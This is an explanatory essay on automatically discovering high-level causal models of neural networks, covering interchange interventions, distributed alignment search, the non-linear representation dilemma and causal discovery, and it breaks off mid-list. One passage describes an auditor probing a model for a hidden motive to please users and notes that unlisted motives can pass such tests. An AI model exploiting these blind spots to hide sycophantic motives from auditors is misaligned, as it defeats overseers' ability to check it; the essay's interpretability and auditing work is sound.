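# Discovering high-level causal models of neural networks automatically

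## How researchers test whether a network runs a given algorithm

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs are correct. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all its weights, as well as its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way from input to output. But reading these numbers doesn't by itself show which algorithm the network runs. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, or use some unfamiliar method, and its answers would be the same in each case. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which algorithm a trained network runs.

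Researchers usually start by guessing a small algorithm that the network might run. They then edit the network's activations and check whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. In automatic discovery of high-level causal models, researchers try to use a procedure to produce the algorithm instead of guessing it. Readers need to understand the test to see how much such a procedure would have to supply, and the test's terms come from the study of cause and effect.

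### Causal models and three kinds of evidence

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM by four parts: the model's own variables, background variables whose values come from outside the model, a function for each of the model's own variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable's value from the variable's parents, which are its direct causes inside the model, and some of the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph of the model.

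An intervention replaces one or more of these functions. A hard intervention replaces the function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its parents, but everything downstream still depends on the variable. A soft intervention replaces the function with a different one.

A neural network fits the definition of a causal model. Each activation is a variable, the weights determine the function that computes it, and the arrows follow the network's connections. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) leave out probability and treat these networks as deterministic causal models, because the same input always produces the same output.

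The computer scientist Judea Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* divides evidence about causes into three levels, from weakest to strongest. Observational evidence can help show what a symptom implies about a disease. Interventional evidence can help show whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and counterfactual evidence can help show whether aspirin stopped a headache that has already gone. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model (SCM), data from one level cannot answer every question at the next.

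Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to language models, using the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request. If a pattern of activations in some layer predicts refusal, that is observational evidence, and it shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is interventional evidence, and it holds for the conditions tested. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied. Researchers do mix up the rungs. In a pilot study, the team graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports.

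Counterfactuals are hard to test in medicine because researchers can't rerun a patient's history with one thing changed. The standard method is to infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and compute what follows. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists these steps as abduction, action and prediction. The first step is trivial in a network, because researchers can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) distinguishes interpretability from the study of weather or brains because interpretability researchers know the low-level model perfectly. Yet Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds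 of counterfactual. A rerun is enough to test a claim about a particular neuron, but testing a claim about a concept such as "this request is harmful" also requires showing which activations carry the concept.

### When a small model describes a large one

Causal abstraction is the relation that would show it. It holds between a low-level model, here the network, and a high-level model, a small SCM with variables that a person can interpret, when both give the same account of what interventions do. Two translations connect the levels. The state map τ turns a full set of activations into values for the high-level variables. The intervention map ω turns an edit to the network into an edit to the high-level model. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model and i for an edit to L. The condition in *Causal Abstraction* is then

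τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i)), for every edit i that ω translates.

On the left, one edits the network, runs it, and translates the result into the terms of the high-level model. On the right, one translates the edit first and then runs the high-level model with it. The two results must be equal, or in mathematical terms, the diagram must commute. A single edit that gives different results refutes the claim that H abstracts L under those maps. The claim covers only edits that ω translates.

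Constructive abstraction, a relatively simple version, builds the maps by sorting neurons into one group for each high-level variable and a remainder that the description ignores. Geiger and colleagues show that every such alignment consists of dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging the values within each group, so that a range of real numbers becomes, say, True or False.

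They also built a small network by hand that satisfies the condition exactly. It takes two pairs of shapes and returns True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs. In a companion notebook, the network and the algorithm agree on all 81, on the 81² edits that copy values from one input into another, and on the 81³ edits (over half a million) that copy from two inputs at once. Researchers can't check a language model this completely, so they sample edits and report a score.

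A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives this definition as the formal account of when a high-level description is correct. However, Lorenz and Tull caution that several closely related versions are in use, with no consensus about which one suits which situation.

### One swap in a network that adds three numbers

The main edits are interchange interventions, which many researchers know as activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, and on another, the source. They then run the network on the base again, overwriting some of its activations with their values from the source run.

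*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method with a network that adds x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes S = x + y at some internal location and then computes S + z. Take (1,2,3) as the base input, which normally gives 6, and (4,5,9) as the source input, where S is 9. Researchers run the network on the base but replace the activation at that location with the one from the source. If the location carries x + y, the network must now output 9 + 3 = 12. A rival hypothesis is that the network computes S = y + z first and then adds x. In that case the source's S is 14, and the swap should give 1 + 14 = 15. The swap can therefore distinguish two algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary input.

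The choice of source matters because different hypotheses can predict the same output. The 2021 paper illustrates the method with base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), for which both hypotheses predict 12 because each number in the source is three more than the matching number in the base. The source (4,5,9) separates those two hypotheses, but a location that carries z alone would also give 12. The table lists the output after the swap for each quantity the location could contribute to the sum, again with base (1,2,3).

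| The location carries | Source (4,5,6) | Source (4,5,9) | Source (4,6,9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 | 19 |

Only the last source gives eight different answers. Researchers don't have a complete list of rows for a real network, so the 2021 procedure requires agreement on all pairs of base and source before they conclude that the hypothesis holds.

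The network and the high-level model rarely agree completely, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. IIA is stricter than ordinary accuracy. According to an introduction from Stanford AI Lab, a network can answer every question correctly and still score poorly on IIA if its solution differs from the proposed one or is in a different part of the network than proposed.

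Swaps of this kind can't distinguish a location that stores x and y separately, to be added later, from one that stores their sum, because both produce the same row of the table.

### Distributed alignment search

So far we have assumed that the variable's location is known. In practice researchers have to find it, and a modern network has an astronomically large number of candidate groups of neurons. Groups of neurons may also be the wrong places to look. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron holds a blend of both inputs, and the network outputs True when the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. If the first neuron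 carried p, then replacing its value on the base input (0,1) with its value on the source input (1,1) should change the answer to True. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays False. Rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees gives a first coordinate that equals p exactly, so p is stored in a combination of the two neurons. Swapping that coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer changes to True as predicted.

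Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right coordinate system by optimization:

1. Write down a high-level model and choose the variables to locate. Freeze this model and the network, so that neither changes from here on.
2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
3. Start from some rotation of that layer's activations. For many pairs of base and source, rotate the activations of both, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
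4. Compare the output with the one that the high-level model gives after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that each reduce the mismatch.
5. Score the final rotation by IIA.

Later work has changed some of these steps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the number of dimensions instead of requiring a manual search. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) computes the score on pairs held out from training, which guards against a rotation that fits only the training pairs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotation as one case of an invertible alignment function, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behavior under study.

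In the 2023 results on the two-pairs task, this time with a trained network, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. The perfect score came from the first of three layers, and scores in the third were around 0.5. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.

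A second experiment used BERT, an early language model from Google, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs between them. DAS again found a perfect alignment, this time with a high-level model that has one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal"). Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation within the coordinates that seemed to represent entailment. It split them almost perfectly, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98, into one part for each word's identity, which showed that the network was storing the two words side by side. This is the same blind spot as in the adding example, and it occurred despite a score of 100%. A similar attempt to extract the first shape's identity from the equality network failed, so that network does seem to store the abstract relation.

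Researchers also tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above chance, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. With enough random structure to search, DAS can find an alignment even in a network that has learned nothing. A later proof shows that alignment maps with no restriction on their form can fit any algorithm.

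### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require no hypothesis about the task. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the network under study. Its encoder φ turns an activation vector a into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder ψ rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. Training minimizes ‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁, in which the first term measures the error of the rebuilt vector and the second, with weight λ, penalizes many or large entries. Each entry in the list is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature becomes active for one recognizable thing, and a person or a language model then reads the passages that activate it and writes a label. The result is a dictionary of candidate variables, with no causal arrows or functions connecting them. Joshi and colleagues note that a low training loss does not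 identify a unique dictionary, because different sparse solutions can do about equally well.

### What the researcher supplies by hand

The 2021 procedure has three stages: formulate a hypothesis as a causal model, search for an alignment, and verify it by interchange interventions. The hypothesis comes from outside the network, and Geiger and colleagues suggest taking candidate models from linguistics and cognitive science. Their main case study uses pairs of sentences with nested quantifiers and negations, and the task is to classify the logical relation between the two sentences. A BERT model reached 88% accuracy, and interchange interventions showed that it partly follows a tree-shaped algorithm from natural logic. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure. The dataset's creators had used that same algorithm to produce the labels, so the researchers already had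 a correct algorithm for the task before they examined the network.

One can divide what they supplied, together with what they searched for, into four unknowns. The adding network shows each of them.

- The variables: that there is an intermediate quantity S at all, and which values it can take.
- The arrows: that x and y feed into S, and z does not.
- The functions: that S is the sum of x and y, and not their maximum or their difference.
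- The alignment map: which activations, in which coordinate system, carry S.

Of the four unknowns, DAS learns only the fourth. The researcher supplies the other three at step 1, and they never change. *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, 2023), a short talk, presents the same division of labor, in which the researcher states a hypothesis about how the model solves the task and gradient descent looks for where a high-level variable is stored. The 2023 experiments compared three high-level models for each task, but people had written all three. "Automatic discovery" can therefore mean different things, depending on which of the four unknowns a method learns and which a person supplies.

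A method that starts from a hypothesis can also partly automate discovery. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by whether swaps on them agree with the hypothesis, which separates regions where the proposed model is nearly perfect from regions where it fails. On a toy logic task, this was enough to build the correct hypothesis over several rounds. The method still needs a task and an initial hypothesis, and the paper describes it as a structured program search, not a general solution.

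### What it would mean to have found the right model

If one procedure supplies some of the missing parts, a second procedure might supply different ones from the same evidence. The set of models that researchers cannot distinguish using the available evidence is called an equivalence class. A model, or part of one, is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it, except for a stated set of harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the variables.

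In the adding network, if the only evidence is the swap with source (4,5,6), then "x + y first", "x + z first" and "y + z first" all belong to one equivalence class, and no search method can determine which is right. The swap with (4,6,9) splits this class. Some ambiguity remains no matter which swaps are run. For instance, a network might store twice the sum and halve it later, which most people would regard as the same algorithm on a different scale. It might also store x and y separately, rather than their sum. That difference matters to anyone who wants to know where the addition takes place, and resolving this ambiguity takes a different experiment, such as the second rotation that exposed the two words in BERT.

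How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues propose that steering a model's behavior may require identifying only the subspace that holds a concept, not the individual directions within it, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates. In both cases, an identifiability theorem's guarantee applies to a trained network only if the network satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

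### Where hand-made hypotheses run out

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) classes the methods that grew out of causal abstraction as top-down and contrasts them with bottom-up methods, which begin from data. Top-down methods work best where people already understand the task. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, observe that we can propose a logic for two-digit addition "because we master this task". For a network that predicts how proteins fold, researchers have no comparable list of steps to write down and cannot enumerate the candidates. A failed test is little help to them, because a low IIA counts against only one high-level model under one family of alignment maps and gives no guidance on what to try next.

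The same difficulty applies to motives, where it matters more for safety. An auditor who suspects that a model shapes its answers to please the user can write down a variable for the user's opinion, look for it with DAS, and swap its value. But if the model's answers depend on a consideration that no auditor has thought of, no high-level model includes a variable for it, and no swap tests for it. The hypotheses that people did write down could all score close to 100% on the inputs they tested while the unlisted motive still affects the model's answers on other inputs.

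## Why a good fit does not single out one algorithm

A procedure that writes its own high-level models could produce thousands, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Choosing the model with the highest interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) fails even on the adding task. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for seven quantities at each of its 12 layers: the three numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total. The total had an IIA of 100% at every layer. But a high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the total does not describe how the network adds, because that variable is the answer. Pîslar and colleagues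 call this model the trivial model. Every task has one, and a search that only maximized IIA could always return it.

Researchers can exclude the trivial model by hand, but many other models would still fit equally well. This is because a flexible alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit, and several algorithms often fit even when the map is simple.

### Any algorithm fits if the alignment map is free

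DAS uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction would accept any change of coordinates that can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens if researchers allow all such maps. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
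2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network never loses information about its input. Mathematicians call such a function injective.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
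5. The network answers every input correctly.

Any algorithm for the task is then a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the swapped values come from runs on actual inputs. This means some alignment map gives the algorithm an IIA of exactly 100%.

The proof relies on the second assumption and on the fact that there are more real numbers than even an infinite list can hold. If the inputs can be listed, so can all the activation settings that ever occur at a layer, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. There are therefore more than enough real numbers to give each setting its own. The alignment map writes this number into every coordinate. Because different inputs never share a setting, any single coordinate then identifies the input and so determines the value of every variable in every algorithm.

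A swap puts the source input's number in one coordinate and leaves the base input's number in the others. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. The third assumption guarantees that some activations produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

In the adding network, take (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,9) as the source. If the hypothesis is that the network computes x + y first, swapping in that sum from the source gives 9 + 3, so the designer of the alignment map chooses activations that make the network output 12. If the hypothesis is that it computes y + z first, the swap gives 1 + 14, so the designer chooses activations that make it output 15. Both hypotheses then pass every test on the same network, because the alignment map does the addition and the network only turns the result into an output.

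The construction would fail if a layer discarded information. For example, if a layer kept only the total of the three numbers, no map could recover x + y from it. But complete loss seems to be rare. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random real numbers. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption is less secure because some language models have words in their vocabulary that they can never rank first, though this seems to be rare.

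### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the coordinates unchanged, a linear map as in DAS, and a non-linear map built from a small reversible neural network. They scored each map on swaps held out from its training.

Their first task was the one with two pairs of shapes, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the algorithms that compute one or both equalities scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, they scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so the scores no longer suggested where the network stores these variables. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights in the best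 of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences that name two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The high-level algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in four models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. Only the two largest learn the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm aligned perfectly with all four models before any training. These untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

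The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as it should if it measures whether the model has learned the algorithm.

One algorithm for the shapes task did not fit the network well. It copies the first shape into a variable and does everything else in one step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but stayed below 55% when it had to fit 1,280,000. The trained network retains the first shape, but it stores inputs with the same pattern of equalities very close together. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same pattern were about 45 times closer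 than the closest pairs with different patterns, compared with about twice as close in the raw input. A map of limited size can't separate them. So in practice, the claim that any algorithm can be fitted holds only for algorithms that the chosen map is powerful enough to impose, and researchers have no general way to tell in advance which ones those are.

### Several algorithms can fit even with simple maps

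Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that avoiding complicated maps isn't enough to single out one algorithm. They used networks small enough to check every candidate, and they read each true-or-false variable directly from the activations of particular neurons, with no change of coordinates.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as checking that A or B is true but not both, or checking for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. There are 56 such formulas up to three gates deep. They searched in both of the directions that interpretability researchers use. In one, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself,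 and then interpreted its neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started with an algorithm and used swaps to look for its variables in the network. Neither direction led to a unique answer at either step.

| What could have been unique | How the team checked | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Ran every possible subnetwork on its own | 85 subnetworks made no errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates | 536 per circuit on average |
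| The algorithm | Tested two candidate algorithms with swaps | Both reached an IIA of 100% |
| The location of an algorithm | Tried all groups of neurons for both candidates | 159 perfect placements in total |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 different explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts with algorithms. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the team had to skip the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

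These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network may compute a quantity twice, or carry it forward from one layer to the next, and then both placements are correct. The disagreement in the third row of the table is harder to explain this way, because its two algorithms compute different intermediate quantities.

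It is unclear whether results from such tiny networks carry over to large ones. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added gate, up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This suggests that larger tasks might help. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, they found 3,209 circuits that work. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would. They also doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve it, since that would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

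Perhaps we don't need to settle which algorithm a network implements. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations. Méloux and colleagues note that if an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, one could accept it without asking whether it is the only one. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model on familiar inputs, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, who also has to worry about untested inputs.

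### Why a wider search finds more false matches

So far the trouble has come from models that fit perfectly. A search also runs a more ordinary risk, which is that some wrong models will pass by luck. Suppose that a wrong model correctly predicts the network's output on a randomly chosen swap with probability q. It then passes n independent swaps with probability qⁿ, and a search through m such models will find about

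m × qⁿ

that pass every time. All of the candidates solve the task, and many swaps can't tell them apart, so q may well be high. With q = 0.9 and 100 swaps, a single wrong hypothesis has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing. If a program tries a million wrong hypotheses of the same quality, about 27 will pass. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence for a model that came from a large search than for one that a researcher wrote down beforehand.

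Removing lucky matches takes relatively few extra swaps, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In this example, using 175 swaps instead of 100 would reduce the expected number of false matches from 27 to 0.01. More swaps cannot remove wrong models with q = 1, because these agree with the network on every swap that researchers could draw. The two perfect algorithms in the XOR network belong to this group.

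The calculation also leaves out the alignment map. Researchers train a new map for each candidate, and this raises q because the training adjusts the map to make the candidate's predictions come true. Scoring each map on held-out swaps corrects for this. But if researchers use those scores to pick the best of a million candidates, the held-out swaps are no longer an independent test of the winner, and they need a third set to find out how good it is.

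### Unseen inputs and untrained controls

The most direct reply to the theorem is that it proves only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues accept this and describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Building it requires knowing every input and every swap in advance, and nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from a limited sample or that it would work on new inputs.

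Their own results depend heavily on how the test data differ from the training data. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and the untrained 410-million-parameter model appeared to fit the algorithm perfectly. When the two sets used different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with non-linear maps. The fully trained model still reached a perfect score with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a linear map. Much of the success on the untrained model must therefore have come from maps that had memorized particular names. This is good evidence that a strict split between training and test data can reveal a meaningless fit, though it comes from a single algorithm on a single task.

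The comparison also shows the value of an untrained control, in which researchers run the same search, with the same kind of map, on a copy of the network with random weights and report both scores. If the untrained copy does just as well, for example if both networks reach an IIA of 100% on indirect objects, the score reflects the power of the map and not anything the network has learned.

But the gap between a network's trained and untrained scores doesn't reliably measure what it has learned. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before, possibly because training had confined their activations to fewer directions. And the comparison can show only that training made some difference. If two rival algorithms both score 100% on the trained network and 50% on the untrained one, the comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

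### Linear maps help if the network stores its variables linearly

Limiting the search to linear maps does let researchers distinguish some competing algorithms. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task involves three pairs of vectors, and the answer is True if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm checks the middle pair once, checks whether the first or last pair matches, and returns True if both checks succeed. The other checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, separately checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and returns True if either check succeeds. The team trained a separate network to use each algorithm.

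With linear maps, each network's real algorithm scored essentially 100% in the layer where the team had put it. The rival algorithm scored about 65% in one network and about 75% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

This is encouraging for DAS, but the experiment favored linear maps. The team's training method had placed each variable in its own set of neurons, the simplest arrangement for a linear map to capture. Normal training does not push a network toward this arrangement. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found sequences stored non-linearly in recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. On a network like that, a linear search could give the correct algorithm a low score.

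This leaves researchers with what the team calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss algorithms that the network uses, but if they allow more powerful maps, they may find algorithms that it doesn't use. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Researchers faced the same trade-off in an earlier debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never resolved it. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case. They lean towards linear encoding for the indirect-object task because the linear scores followed the model's own progress, but say they can't justify this intuition formally.

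### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

We might also trust a high-level model if it predicts something that wasn't used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict when Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer incorrectly on inputs unlike those they had used to locate its variables (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025).

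Their best method, counterfactual simulation, first uses DAS on ordinary inputs to find the activations that carry a variable. It then runs the network on an unfamiliar input, copies those activations into runs on many ordinary inputs that the network answers correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the high-level model predicts. If they usually do, the network probably computed the variable properly on the unfamiliar input, and its answer there is probably right.

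Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, each with two kinds of change to the inputs, such as added typos or a different language. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task and change to the input | Counterfactual simulation | Best method that ignores causal role |
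|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Is a price within a range, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, added distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 |

The alternatives included the model's confidence and classifiers trained on its activations. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was small on the exam questions. These range from law to algebra and share little apart from their format, so the high-level model for them leaves out most of the computation needed to answer them.

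This kind of test can distinguish between candidates that IIA can't. On ordinary inputs, variables with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had a near-perfect IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two locations have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts errors.

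However, the team took the high-level model for each task from earlier research. They compared different activations and ways of using them, but did not compare rival algorithms for the same task. The results show that a good causal account can be useful on unfamiliar inputs, but it is not yet known whether a wrong algorithm with perfect IIA would do noticeably worse.

### Dividing the inputs among several models

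Scores are also hard to interpret when no candidate fits well. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description of something else. Pîslar and colleagues found intermediate scores for several partial sums in GPT-2 small's middle layers. The three numbers were still separate in the first four layers, and only the total remained by layer 11. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two sums, probably because this type of model processes text from left to right and can't use z when it gets to y.

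They suggest that the network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so different high-level models should apply to different inputs. The trivial model covers the inputs that no informative model can explain. Each hypothesis then gets a score for faithfulness, which is its IIA, and a score for strength, which is the share of inputs it doesn't assign to the trivial model. The trivial model by itself has perfect faithfulness but zero strength, so a search that uses both scores no longer favors it.

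To divide the inputs, the team first tests each model on swaps between every pair of inputs. For each model, a program then collects as many inputs as it can while keeping the average IIA above a chosen threshold. The program assigns the largest of these sets to its model, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs.

On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models could explain at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. One combination of models explained 75% and another 88%. Combined models also did better on the adding task at strict thresholds. The advantage disappeared at an IIA threshold of 80%, because single models could cover all of the inputs.

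The extra freedom makes false matches more likely in an automatic search, because there are far more ways to divide inputs among models than there are models. The program also returns a list of inputs for each model rather than a rule for choosing between models. The lists are enough when one can test all 64 or 1,000 possible inputs, but for a language model, someone would still have to work out what the inputs on each list have in common to predict which model applies to a new input.

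### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers who can't settle on one algorithm may still be able to tell whether two networks use the same one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and turns this principle into a test called Congruity.

The test begins by making variants of the first network, changing only components that have no effect on the task, so each variant should still run the same algorithm. It then measures whether a linear map converts the first network's activations more accurately into those of a variant or into those of the second network. It does the same with the two networks' roles reversed and repeats the whole comparison many times. The two networks score 1 if the map to the other network is more accurate about half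 the time, which makes them indistinguishable by this measure, and 0 if the map to a variant is always more accurate.

One test of congruity used six hand-written algorithms, so the correct answers were known. Each algorithm decides whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 network variants per algorithm, networks that shared an algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the task of identifying indirect objects, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity scores matched this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they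 learn to one with 2.8 billion.

The method doesn't produce an algorithm, and someone still has to interpret at least one of the networks. For the language models, it also relied on circuits that other researchers had already extracted, since these show which components one can safely change. The theory behind it runs into the same difficulty as IIA. Its main guarantee has the form

distance between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + difference between activations + error terms,

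where κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the networks that implement each algorithm can differ from one another. If researchers allow every possible alignment map, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, and κ₁ and κ₂ become as large as they can be. Similar activations are then no evidence of similar algorithms. The guarantee is useful only if researchers first restrict the maps, as they must for IIA.

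### Stating what a score is evidence for

All these methods depend on some restriction, so a score is hard to interpret unless researchers report the restriction with it. In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state exactly which quantity they claim to have found and which assumptions would let their evidence identify it.

A report of the indirect-object result would give the share of swaps of the order variable that change the 410-million-parameter model's answer as predicted on sentences with new names. It would also give the layer, the number of dimensions, the type of map, the untrained model's score and the rival algorithms tried. It would state the main assumption, that the model stores the order of the names linearly, so that a reader who doubts this assumption would know which part of the result depends on it.

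## Learning the arrows with causal discovery algorithms

In the methods described so far, a person decides which variables in the high-level model affect which others. Causal discovery algorithms try to work this out from data. Statisticians and computer scientists developed them for subjects such as medicine and genetics, where experiments can be slow, expensive or unethical, so most of the algorithms use only passive observations. The algorithms need a list of variables and many joint measurements of them. We assume for now that someone has supplied the right variables and only the arrows are missing.

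### How the PC algorithm finds a graph

PC, one of the oldest of these algorithms, is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on tests of independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are independent given a third variable if this holds among cases where the third has the same value.

Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, go through the algorithm with four variables, two of which cause a third, which causes the fourth. For instance, rain and a sprinkler on a timer might both make the grass wet, and wet grass might make people's shoes wet, with some randomness at each step. Given daily records of all four, PC works as follows:

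1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
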